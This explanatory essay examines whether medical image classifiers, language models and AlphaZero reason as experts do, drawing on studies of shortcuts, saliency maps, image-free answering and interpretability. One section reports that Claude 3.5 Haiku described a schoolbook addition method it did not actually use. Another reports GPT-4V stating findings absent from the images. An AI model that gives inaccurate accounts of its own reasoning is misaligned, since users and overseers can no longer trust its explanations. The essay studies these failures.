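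The researchers looked for the cues with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influence the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, image corners and the diaphragm. The researchers then confirmed that the markers affected the output by swapping them between X-rays. Putting a marker from a positive X-ray into a negative one raised the network's probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Only 4 of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The reverse swap lowered the positive X-ray's probability only to about 99%, so the marker wasn't the network's only evidence. A random sample of other X-rays gave similar results.

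The researchers cropped every X-ray to its central 75% to remove the markers and retrained the network, but it did no better at new hospitals. DeGrave suggests that the images contained many shortcuts, so a network that lost one could use another. Collecting positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals over the same period helped more. A network trained on this data scored 0.80 on the outside images, compared with 0.70 for one trained on the original Spanish dataset, which had about twenty times as many images.

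A good score at another hospital can also be misleading. In both of the original datasets, men were more likely than women to be positive for COVID-19. Networks trained to identify a patient's sex in one dataset could do so accurately in the other. A COVID-19 detector could therefore use sex as a shortcut and still do fairly well on outside images.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check data for shortcuts before anyone relies on a detector. The method tests whether networks, each sensitive to one kind of shortcut, can separate positive from negative images. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the two groups in COVIDx, a widely available early dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. The check covers only the shortcuts that someone has thought to test for.

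### Why a heat map over the lungs is weak evidence

Several developers of COVID-19 detectors had published their own heat maps and reported no shortcuts. DeGrave found that these developers typically showed only one to three maps. If a shortcut were visible in 20% of a detector's heat maps, there would be about a 51% chance (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) that none of three randomly chosen maps would show it. Maps chosen because they looked convincing would be even less likely to show it.

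Some heat maps also depend very little on the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of this:

1. Replace the network's trained weights with random values, starting with the layers nearest the output. The heat map should change as the network loses what it learned.
2. Train another network on the same images with shuffled labels. Its heat maps should differ from those of the properly trained network, because there was nothing meaningful for it to learn.

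Some popular methods failed both tests. Adebayo and colleagues compared them to edge detection, which outlines the objects in a picture without any training. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a network that was trained on shuffled labels and recognised handwritten digits no better than chance. Many methods still produced a sensible-looking explanation of how it had recognised a zero.

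One reason is that some methods multiply the network's sensitivity at each pixel by the pixel's own value, so the picture appears in the resulting map. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives the example of a bird whose outline stayed visible in such maps however much of the network was random. A neat outline of the lungs could likewise come from the X-ray itself. The textbook adds that passing these tests is only a minimum requirement.

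Even a faithful heat map shows only where a classifier found its evidence, not what the evidence was. A chest drain passes into the same part of the chest as the collapsed lung it treats, so a classifier that relies on the drain is almost as likely to produce a map centred there as one that relies on the lung. A map that highlights a left-right marker is more informative, because a classifier that relied only on signs of disease would be unlikely to produce it. Heat maps are therefore more useful for identifying a possible shortcut than for ruling one out.

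### Skin lesions that dermatologists compared

Heat maps are particularly unhelpful for skin lesions, because colour, texture and pigment patterns occur in the same place. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead asked what would have to change in a picture for a classifier to change its answer. A picture altered this way is called a counterfactual image.

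The researchers examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a deadly skin cancer, from harmless lesions that look like it. Two of them, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, are smartphone apps. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic model whose creators called its performance "dermatologist-level". ModelDerm is an earlier version of a product approved for sale in Europe. The fifth is a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma competition.

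For each classifier, the researchers trained a second network, the generator, to redraw pictures of lesions. Its training had three goals:

- The new picture should look real. Another network tried to tell generated pictures from photographs, and the generator learned to fool it.
- The classifier should give the new picture a chosen score, such as 0.05 for almost certainly benign or 0.95 for almost certainly malignant.
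- The generator should be able to turn the new picture back into something close to the original. This discouraged it from drawing a different lesion altogether.

In an earlier version of the method, the generator learned to imitate real pictures that had received the chosen score. It could therefore add things that often accompany malignant-looking lesions but don't affect the classifier. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues trained it to imitate real pictures in general, to make irrelevant changes less likely. They also produced a benign and a malignant version of each lesion and compared the two, since any distortion the generator adds to every picture should appear in both.

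Two dermatologists judged pairs based on 100 pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of skin, and 92 ordinary photographs. They didn't know which classifier a pair came from or which version the classifier had called malignant. For each pair, they chose the version that looked more like melanoma and described the differences, at first in their own words so that a fixed list wouldn't limit what they noticed. The table gives some of the results.

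| Difference between the versions | Established sign of melanoma? | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Yes | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermatoscope pictures |
| More colours in the lesion | Yes | Usually towards malignant |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Yes | Towards malignant in some, most clearly the competition model |
| Darker surrounding skin | No | Towards malignant in ordinary photographs |
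| Hair on surrounding skin | No | Usually towards benign in dermatoscope pictures |
| Pinker surrounding skin | No | Towards benign in DeepDerm, towards malignant in Scanoma |

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. ModelDerm's exception may simply be due to its developers having trained it only on ordinary photographs.

Because each pair could differ in several ways at once, the researchers tested colour separately, since it is easy to change without altering anything else. They shifted the tint of all 20,260 dermatoscope pictures in their collection. Making the pictures pinker lowered DeepDerm's malignancy scores by up to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised Scanoma's, which matched what the dermatologists had seen. A change of lighting or camera settings could therefore alter a diagnosis.

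### What a partial match supports

The audit supports a separate conclusion about each sign. It provides good evidence that most of these classifiers treat a darker lesion as more likely to be melanoma, as dermatologists do. This doesn't mean that they diagnose melanoma as a dermatologist would, because their answer for another patient may depend on hair or lighting.

Scanoma called one harmless lesion malignant partly because of its dark, irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied it. It called another harmless lesion malignant partly because the surrounding skin lacked visible grooves. Someone who saw only the first mistake might have concluded that Scanoma was as cautious as a dermatologist, and for the same reasons.

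Scanoma agreed with dermatologists most often about which version of an image looked more malignant, but other classifiers were better at identifying melanoma. All five classifiers performed poorly on a collection of biopsied lesions that none of them had seen in training and that included many patients with dark skin.

Darker surrounding skin pushed classifiers towards a malignant diagnosis, which may help explain their poor performance on dark skin. The effect was strongest in the competition model, whose training pictures showed only light skin. However, the generator may have mixed skin tone with shadow or exposure, so DeGrave and colleagues couldn't tell which the classifiers were responding to. Responding to either would be a problem, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

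A sign that dermatologists don't use isn't necessarily a shortcut. Brown spots on the surrounding skin can indicate years of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma. Networks can identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which is difficult for eye doctors, so images contain information that experts overlook. Researchers need to find out why an unfamiliar sign predicts the disease and whether it still does so in other clinics, as lighting almost certainly would not.

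The audit could also have missed signs, because the dermatologists could report only differences they noticed and could describe. A faint change might affect a classifier more than an obvious one, so how often a sign appeared in the pairs is only a rough guide to how much the classifier relies on it.

### Models that answer without the image

Newer multimodal models accept text as well as images, so they may also answer correctly from the wording of a question or a patient's history while hardly using the image. The simplest test for this is to ask the same questions without the image.

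*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports such a test with yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Without the X-ray, LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, kept all of its correct answers, and Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 87%. The models that did use the image kept 25% to 41%. Without it, they mostly answered "no" or declined to answer, and "no" was often correct, so those figures don't mean that they sometimes ignored the image when they had it. A text-only model was right 55.3% of the time, compared with 52.0% for always answering "no", and beat two of the multimodal models.

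*ModaLens* (2026) tests what happens when a model also receives the written radiology report. The table shows one model's results on 3,199 cases. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on cases where the correct answer is "yes" and on cases where it is "no", so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question, report and X-ray | 0.931 | 0.908 |
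| Question and report | 0.913 | 0.927 |
| Question only | 0.846 | 0.500 |
| Question and X-ray | 0.773 | 0.479 |

Removing the X-ray lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points and slightly raised balanced accuracy. This is understandable, because the report already describes what a radiologist saw. The last row is more concerning, because the model did no better than guessing when it had to rely on the X-ray. Its accuracy of 0.931 came almost entirely from reading the report, not from skill at reading X-rays. A model could match the 0.846 in the third row without any medical knowledge by always answering "yes", which was correct in 84.6% of cases.

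The strongest general-purpose models now make better use of images. For comparison, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 206 clinical images. Its first diagnosis was right in 8.3% of cases from the image alone and 29.1% with clinical details added. In 412 responses, it reported findings that weren't in the image 258 times.

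*JMed48k* (2026) compares 20 multimodal models on Japanese medical licensing questions with and without their images. It counts the questions that a model answers correctly only with the image and subtracts those it answers correctly only without it:

net effect of the image = p₁₀ − p₀₁

The two shares, p₁₀ and p₀₁, matter separately because they can cancel out in overall accuracy. In one comparison, removing the image changed whether the answer was right on 16.3% of questions but barely changed overall accuracy. For the proprietary models, p₁₀ was large and p₀₁ small, so they were using the images to answer correctly. The specialised medical models mostly answered the same questions correctly with or without the image. When the answer choices appeared only inside the image, these specialised models scored no better than chance.

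Overall scores don't show which models have improved in this way. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on illustrated questions from two medical journals. Models with similar scores diverged sharply when the images were removed. In *IMCBench* (2026), a test based on conversations about skin problems, Claude Opus 4.6 made the most active use of visual details when reasoning about a patient's safety, but describing a lesion accurately didn't guarantee safer advice.

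Removing the image also can't show which part of it a model was using, because a model that looked only for chest drains would do worse without the X-ray too. The 2026 chest X-ray study therefore included a narrower test, in which the researchers covered the region containing the finding. Among the models that used images, this changed only a minority of correct "yes" answers. Some findings may leave traces elsewhere in the chest, but a radiologist who could no longer see the abnormality would usually have less reason to say "yes".

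## Language models that diagnose patients

Chat models such as Claude and GPT-5 learned from text that includes medical textbooks, journal articles and exam questions with their answers. A feature that matches a diagnosis is to be expected in these models, because they could have learned the category from experts' writing. Suppose that such a match has probability 0.95 in a model that reasons as doctors do and 0.93 in one that doesn't. Finding a match would then raise the probability that a model reasons as doctors do from 0.20 to only 0.203.

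High exam scores also don't show whether a model reasons as experts do. GPT-5 answered 95.84% of questions correctly on MedQA, a question set based on the US medical licensing exam, according to *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026). *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5 and three rivals all scored above 95% on Japan's national exam. In *Critique of impure reason*, Sim and Chen (2025) surveyed research on medical language models and found surprisingly few studies of how the models reach their answers. These studies either look inside a model while it works on a case or change the case and see what happens to the answer.

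### How clinicians reason

In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein and colleagues had physicians and students think aloud while examining people trained to play patients. Schmidt and Mamede (2020) report in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* that both groups formed one or a few hypotheses early on, then looked for information that would confirm or refute them. The physicians' hypotheses were better. A doctor's success on one case did not predict success on another, even within a specialty.

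Researchers then studied the knowledge behind the process. Paul Feltovich and Howard Barrows proposed that doctors store diseases as illness scripts, an idea that Henk Schmidt and Henny Boshuizen developed to explain how students become experts. A script has three main parts, which *Illness script development in pre-clinical education through case-based clinical reasoning training* calls enabling conditions, fault and consequences. For pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder, the enabling condition is a pregnancy past about 20 weeks. The fault begins in the placenta and damages the mother's blood vessels. The consequences include high blood pressure, protein in the urine, headaches and disturbed vision.

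Geoffrey Norman and colleagues suggested that doctors also remember individual patients and recognise a new case by its resemblance to an old one. This recognition is fast and largely unconscious. Schmidt and Mamede think several of these forms of knowledge probably coexist, and clinicians do seem to mix methods. *Which Clinical Reasoning Models Are Used by Physiotherapists, Occupational Therapists*, a review of allied health professions, found that 16 of the 19 studies reporting pattern recognition also reported hypothesis testing.

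A model could reason "as experts do" in several ways, and each should produce different behaviour. A model that tests hypotheses should ask the question that best separates the likely diagnoses. If a model uses something like illness scripts, changing an enabling condition should change its diagnosis even when the symptoms stay the same. If a model relies on remembered cases, an irrelevant resemblance to a familiar patient could mislead it, as it can mislead doctors.

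### A diagnosis traced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a diagnosis through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a second network, with 30 million features, to imitate the parts of Haiku that process information at each word.
2. For a single prompt, calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Remove the weak links and group similar features by hand. The result is called an attribution graph.
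3. Suppress a group of features in Haiku and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

The third step is essential because the graph describes the imitation, which reproduces Haiku imperfectly.

The prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. When asked which one other symptom to check for, Haiku answered "visual disturbances". Its other leading answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia. The prompt did not name the disease, but in the graph the patient's details activated features that respond to the word "preeclampsia", and these activated features for further signs of it. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, a rival diagnosis, were also active, but more weakly.

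When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Haiku's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This is good evidence that Haiku's question depended on an intermediate diagnosis, because a model that was merely damaged would be unlikely to produce a sensible question about the rival diagnosis. A stronger test would replace the diagnosis with another one. The researchers made this kind of substitution with a simpler prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

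It is less clear that Haiku was testing hypotheses. A doctor wants the question whose answer will best separate the diagnoses, and this isn't always a question about the most typical symptom. Suppose that pre-eclampsia and gallbladder disease are equally likely, and that two symptoms occur at these invented rates:

| | Pre-eclampsia | Gallbladder disease | Probability of pre-eclampsia if present | If absent |
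|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom A | 80% | 70% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Symptom B | 40% | 5% | 0.89 | 0.39 |

Symptom A is more typical of pre-eclampsia, but asking about B is more useful. A model that had learned only which symptoms writers mention alongside each disease would tend to ask about A. Visual disturbances are both typical of pre-eclampsia and rare in gallbladder disease, so Haiku's choice could reflect either that kind of learned association or a search for symptoms that distinguish the two diseases.

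In a second case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. Haiku asked about chest pain, which is a good way to distinguish heart failure from a sudden blockage of the heart's blood supply. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues again could not tell from the graph whether Haiku had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis. The features for a blockage received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. In a third case, a sudden headache, features for meningitis became active although meningitis was unlikely. The researchers concluded that Haiku applies many rules of thumb in parallel, some more clinically sound than others.

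The strengths of the links can also be interpreted in two ways. Pregnancy contributed by far the most to the pre-eclampsia features, followed by blood pressure. This is consistent with an illness script, in which a clinician considers the disease only if the enabling condition is met. It is also consistent with a crude association, since most writing about pre-eclampsia mentions pregnancy.

The cases had textbook symptoms and one obvious leading diagnosis. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Elstein's finding that skill varies from case to case is another reason for caution, because even a doctor who handled one patient perfectly might do badly with the next.

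### What the model writes about its reasoning

Haiku asked about vision, then explained its question by naming pre-eclampsia and calling visual disturbances a critical warning sign. The attribution graph broadly supports this explanation, but in the same paper Haiku gave an incorrect explanation of how it had worked out a sum.

Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One is approximate and produces a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, and produces a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct answer. But when the researchers asked how it got 95, Haiku described the method schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in that longer exchange and found the same two routes.

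Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues explain this by how the model learned each skill. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but it learned to add through training that adjusted its internal calculations until they gave the right output. A model trained on medical writing could likewise learn to explain a diagnosis as a doctor would, while separately learning its own method of reaching one.

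An unfamiliar method can still be a good one. Haiku doesn't add the way its explanation describes, but it has learned something general enough to use outside arithmetic problems. Its feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also helps it predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for numbers that end in 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

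A false explanation does not distinguish a model from an expert either, since the clinicians whom Nisbett and Wilson discuss also misjudged how heavily they relied on each test score. A rationale in good medical language is therefore weak evidence about how a model or a clinician reached a diagnosis. For the man with swollen ankles, Haiku listed several sound reasons for asking about chest pain, but the graph did not show whether any of them had affected its choice.

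### Removing the right answer

Multiple-choice exam questions are easy to change without changing the patient's case. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether this was now the right choice, and the researchers kept the 68 questions where it was. They argued that a model that reasons through the medicine should do as well as before, because the medicine hasn't changed.

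| Model | Correct, original questions | Correct, modified questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 18 and 25 correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini lost the fewest. Both are reasoning models, meaning their developers trained them to work through a problem at length before answering.

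Bedi and colleagues interpret the losses as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. This contrast is too sharp for medicine, because experienced doctors match patterns all the time. The important difference is between recognising what the patient needs and recognising a familiar answer. A doctor who thinks a patient needs only reassurance can pick "none" when reassurance isn't on the list, but a model that depends on seeing a familiar option cannot.

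*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that models respond to the answer options themselves. When the researchers hid the questions and showed only the four options, some of the larger models still chose correctly more than half the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers also wrote seven versions of each medical question, including one with no options and one with "None of the provided options" in place of the right answer. GPT-5-mini scored above 80% on most versions, but got all seven right for fewer than two thirds of the questions. This is a demanding standard, since a model that scored 93% on each version, with unrelated errors, would get all seven right only about 60% of the time (0.93⁷ ≈ 0.60). Models with extra medical training were no more consistent across versions than general ones.

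A model may also choose wrongly on a modified question because it lacks the knowledge or is reluctant to reject every option. Bedi and colleagues didn't give their test to doctors, so it doesn't show how many experts would share that reluctance. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined this reluctance using difficult published cases from the medical journal JAMA. Each case had three wrong options and a fourth for choosing none of them, and the wording of the fourth varied. When it read "None of the Above", GPT-4o chose it about 30% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 50%. GPT-5.2 chose it 25% of the time when it read "I don't know" and 20% when it read "I need assistance". Random guessing would give 25%.

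These results are worrying in a tool that patients consult, but "I don't know" may be the wrong answer for a model that has worked out the diagnosis and can't find it on the list, so "None of the Above" is the fairer test of reasoning. Guo and colleagues also report that the gap between a model's accuracy at finding the right answer and its accuracy at rejecting wrong ones tends to grow with the model's size. Some of that growth is unavoidable, since a small model that barely does better than guessing has little accuracy to lose.

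In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) controlled for ignorance by keeping only ten-option mathematics questions that a model had answered correctly every time they asked. They then removed the correct option, let the model abstain, and announced a penalty for wrong answers. The table shows how often models still chose a wrong option.

| Model | Told only about the penalty | Also told to abstain if no option is valid |
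|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 9.1% |

With the fuller instruction, GPT-5 chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19.4% of the time, so the failure is considerably less common than it was with GPT-4.1. The effect of one extra sentence suggests that many of the errors come from following the convention that every exam question has an answer, which a model could do even if it knew the mathematics. Changing the size of the penalty made almost no difference.

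The improvement in mathematics may not carry over to medicine, where answers are less clear-cut. Even with the fuller instruction, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 42.2% of the time on a smaller set of four-option questions from many subjects, all of which it had reliably answered before. GPT-5.2's 50% on the JAMA cases isn't directly comparable, because Guo and colleagues did not exclude cases that the model had got wrong in their original form. Applying Kim and Jung's filter to clinical cases would show how much of that 50% is due to a lack of knowledge.

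### Defining a concept and misapplying it

An exam can test a student's understanding with a few dozen questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same manner, and one good question will expose the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make this idea precise. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each possible example as valid or invalid, and call the correct one f\*. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that, for every interpretation f that a human might hold,

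if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore understand the concept. This inference fails for a model that can misunderstand the concept in ways no person would. The researchers call the resulting false appearance of understanding "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend.

The keystones were definitions of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven models wrote definitions, and 94.2% were correct. After a correct definition, the model had to apply the concept. The models failed 40% of the time when writing a new example and 40% of the time when editing one. When judging whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong about 27% of the time (an error score of 0.55, where guessing scores 1). For example, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate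 lines. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example of a concept and later judge whether that example fit the concept. On a scale where 0 is complete consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. Two reasoning models were far more consistent, with o3-mini scoring 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04. But in a second test, where models graded their own answers to questions they had written, o3-mini scored 0.66 and DeepSeek-R1 0.50.

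The argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it, but the researchers did not test people on the tasks, and the physics student who sorted momentum problems under "Conservation of Energy" is a counterexample. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this objection by adding correct classifications to the keystone, which improved later performance only modestly. The kind of mistake GPT-4o made is stronger evidence for their argument. A student who misapplies a law usually has a consistent but wrong idea of when it holds, whereas GPT-4o offered a word as a rhyme and then judged that it did not rhyme.

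These were models from 2024 and early 2025, and none of the concepts was medical. A medical version could use the patient Haiku assessed. Most models could presumably state that pre-eclampsia normally begins after 20 weeks of pregnancy and can also appear in the days after birth. Researchers could then change "30 weeks" to "14 weeks", which should make an expert doubt the diagnosis. They could also say that the woman gave birth three days ago, which should not make an expert doubt it. A model that relied mainly on the association between pre-eclampsia and pregnancy might get both cases wrong, even if it could state the definition.

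### Cases that unfold in stages

Real patients arrive without a list of options, and doctors learn about them bit by bit. In April 2026, researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham reported a more realistic test. They gave 21 models 29 published cases in stages, beginning with age, sex and symptoms, then adding examination findings and laboratory results. The models were good at the final diagnosis, but all of them failed more than 80% of the time to give an adequate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor should consider at the start. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 were among the best performers, according to 2 Minute Medicine, a service that summarises medical research.

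This seems to be the clearest evidence of a difference from experts, because Elstein's successors found that experts and novices differ in the quality of their early hypotheses. A model that does well only once the laboratory results are in may be skilled at a later and easier step. However, the questions asked for every answer that applied, and strict marking can give a moderately skilled model a high failure rate. If a case listed eight conditions and a model judged each correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, it would get the whole list right in only 17% of cases (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). Medical students marked the answers against a reference manual's answer key, and a practising doctor might not reproduce that list either.

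Other skills are more reliable. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) altered the way patients told their stories and measured how often models changed their judgments. GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max each changed their judgment of which patient was more urgent only about 5% of the time. Contradictions in the story caused more trouble. In 5 of 40 cases with contradictions, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgment while the other three models kept theirs, which suggests that the contradictions had not simply made these cases too hard for all the models.

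None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which probably fail less often than the models tested. Even a lower failure rate would not show how the models reach their answers, because a model can be right by a method that few people would recognise, as Haiku was when it added 36 and 59.

### Testing for a shared process

As in the comparison of language models' errors, shared mistakes are more revealing than shared correct answers. Suppose that a doctor and a model each diagnose 90 of 100 patients correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would be expected to be both right on 81 patients and both wrong on one, so they would agree on who is hard to diagnose in 82 cases. If they share seven of their ten errors, they agree in 94 cases, and Cohen's kappa is

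κ = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.67

This figure needs to be compared with the kappa between two doctors, because some patients are hard for anyone to diagnose. Language models present a further difficulty, because they learn from text that contains doctors' habitual mistakes and could repeat those mistakes without sharing the process that first produced them.

Researchers can reduce this problem by changing the conditions and comparing what helps and harms each learner. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) compared 24 children aged five to seven with a neural network for images. Both learned invented categories of object, such as "modis", from six pairs of pictures. The researchers varied how many pairs had labels, whether size, shape or surface pattern defined the category, and how easy it was to line up the two pictures in a pair. The table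 averages their results over the other conditions.

| What defined the category | Children | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Shape | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Pattern | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| All conditions | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The children and the network had nearly the same overall scores, but the children were best at shape and worst at size, and the reverse was true of the network. Extra labels helped the network and made no reliable difference to the children. Making the pictures harder to line up cut the children's average score on size from 0.86 to 0.55, while the network's rose from 0.90 to 1.00. The overall scores alone show none of these differences. The design also could not give both learners the same experience, since the network went through its training pictures 200 times.

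A similar experiment with doctors and language models could vary the order of findings, the amount of irrelevant detail, or the patient's resemblance to an earlier one. If doctors recognise cases partly from remembered patients, they might lean towards an earlier diagnosis when a new patient has the same unusual job as the earlier one. A model that used explicit rules should be unaffected. If the model shared the doctors' weakness, that would be better evidence of a shared process than equal accuracy, provided the researchers invented the cases and the model couldn't have read about them.

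It is tempting to take several models and conclude that the one that best predicts doctors' decisions works most like a doctor. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this kind of inference with 20 vision networks and 4.5 million human judgments. In each trial, a person had seen three photographs and picked the odd one out. A network can make the same choice by finding which two pictures it represents most similarly and rejecting the third:

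P(a is the odd one out) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

S_bc is the similarity between pictures b and c, and T sets how random the choices are. Researchers usually first learn a transformation of each network's internal activity that makes its similarities fit people's choices as closely as possible.

Avitan and Golan used one adjusted network to generate artificial answers in place of the human participants' answers, with as much randomness as real people show. They then fitted all 20 networks to these answers from scratch and checked which predicted new answers best. Since they knew which network had produced the data, they could tell whether the method identified it. Even with a few million trials, it did so less than 80% of the time, though this was far above the 5% expected from guessing. The errors were systematic, with some networks repeatedly predicting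 best on data that others had generated.

A main cause was the adjustment, which changed how each network arranged the pictures. More flexible adjustments made the networks better at predicting people's choices but also harder to tell apart. The simulations also made the task easier than it would be with doctors, because the true network was always among the candidates. Nobody has a complete model of a doctor's reasoning to include in such a comparison.

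The same could happen if researchers fine-tuned several language models on a hospital's records until each predicted its doctors' diagnoses. The model that predicts best might simply be the easiest to adjust. Researchers would learn more by leaving the models as they are and choosing patients for whom the competing accounts of clinical reasoning predict different questions, such as the patient with symptoms A and B.

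## Chess concepts in AlphaZero, known and new

AlphaZero, a chess program from the AI company DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. It therefore can't have copied its categories from people, unlike a language model, which can copy a diagnosis from a textbook. If AlphaZero represents something like king safety, that is probably because it plays by the same rules and toward the same goal as human players. AlphaZero also plays better than any person, so researchers can look inside it for categories that experts lack and try to teach those categories to them.

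### How the network and the search work together

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible move, known as the prior, and a value, which forecasts the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The search then works roughly like this:

1. It follows a line of moves from the current position, favouring moves that have a high prior or have led to good values so far.
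2. When it reaches a position it hasn't examined before, the network evaluates that position.
3. It updates its estimates for the moves along the line and starts again.
4. After a fixed number of these simulations, AlphaZero chooses a move, usually one that the search has visited often.

Training adjusts the network so that its prior more closely matches the move probabilities produced by the search, and its value estimate the results of the games. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training targets for the network.

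### Which human concepts the network represents

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts in the network, without the search. They took 100,000 games from an archive and calculated the value of each concept in every position. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, an engine whose programmers had written formulas for features such as mobility and king safety. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They then trained linear probes on every layer of the network, using copies saved at different points during a million training steps.

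For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about training step 32,000 and then improved rapidly. In the trained network, accuracy typically rose over the first ten of 20 blocks of layers and then levelled off. Probes on the raw input and on the untrained network did much worse, so AlphaZero must have learned to represent these concepts in a form that a simple probe can read. For one concept, whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, accuracy kept rising through the whole network. Detecting this threat requires looking one move ahead.

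The preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that the probes recovered some concepts poorly, many of them about pawns. Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which rates combinations of pieces, was readable in early layers but not at the end of the network's main body. Stockfish's score for threats matched AlphaZero's activity more and more closely during training, then less closely as AlphaZero became stronger still. The network may have replaced a crude human formula with something better, or it may keep the information in a form that a linear probe misses.

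*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in another chess model, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be read from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. Lomasov and colleagues also note that the model's strength falls from about 2,750 Elo, a top grandmaster's rating, to nearer amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Grandmasters play Chess960 well, so their concepts seem to carry over to unfamiliar positions better than whatever this model relies on.

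McGrath and colleagues also asked how concepts relate to AlphaZero's forecast of the result. They tried to predict the forecast from piece counts alone:

value ≈ tanh(w₁ × pawns + w₂ × knights + w₃ × bishops + w₄ × rooks + w₅ × queens + b)

Each piece name stands for the player's number of those pieces minus the opponent's. The w's are weights, b is a constant, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Dividing a piece's weight by the pawn's weight gives its value in pawns. After 128,000 steps, these values were close to the ones beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns.

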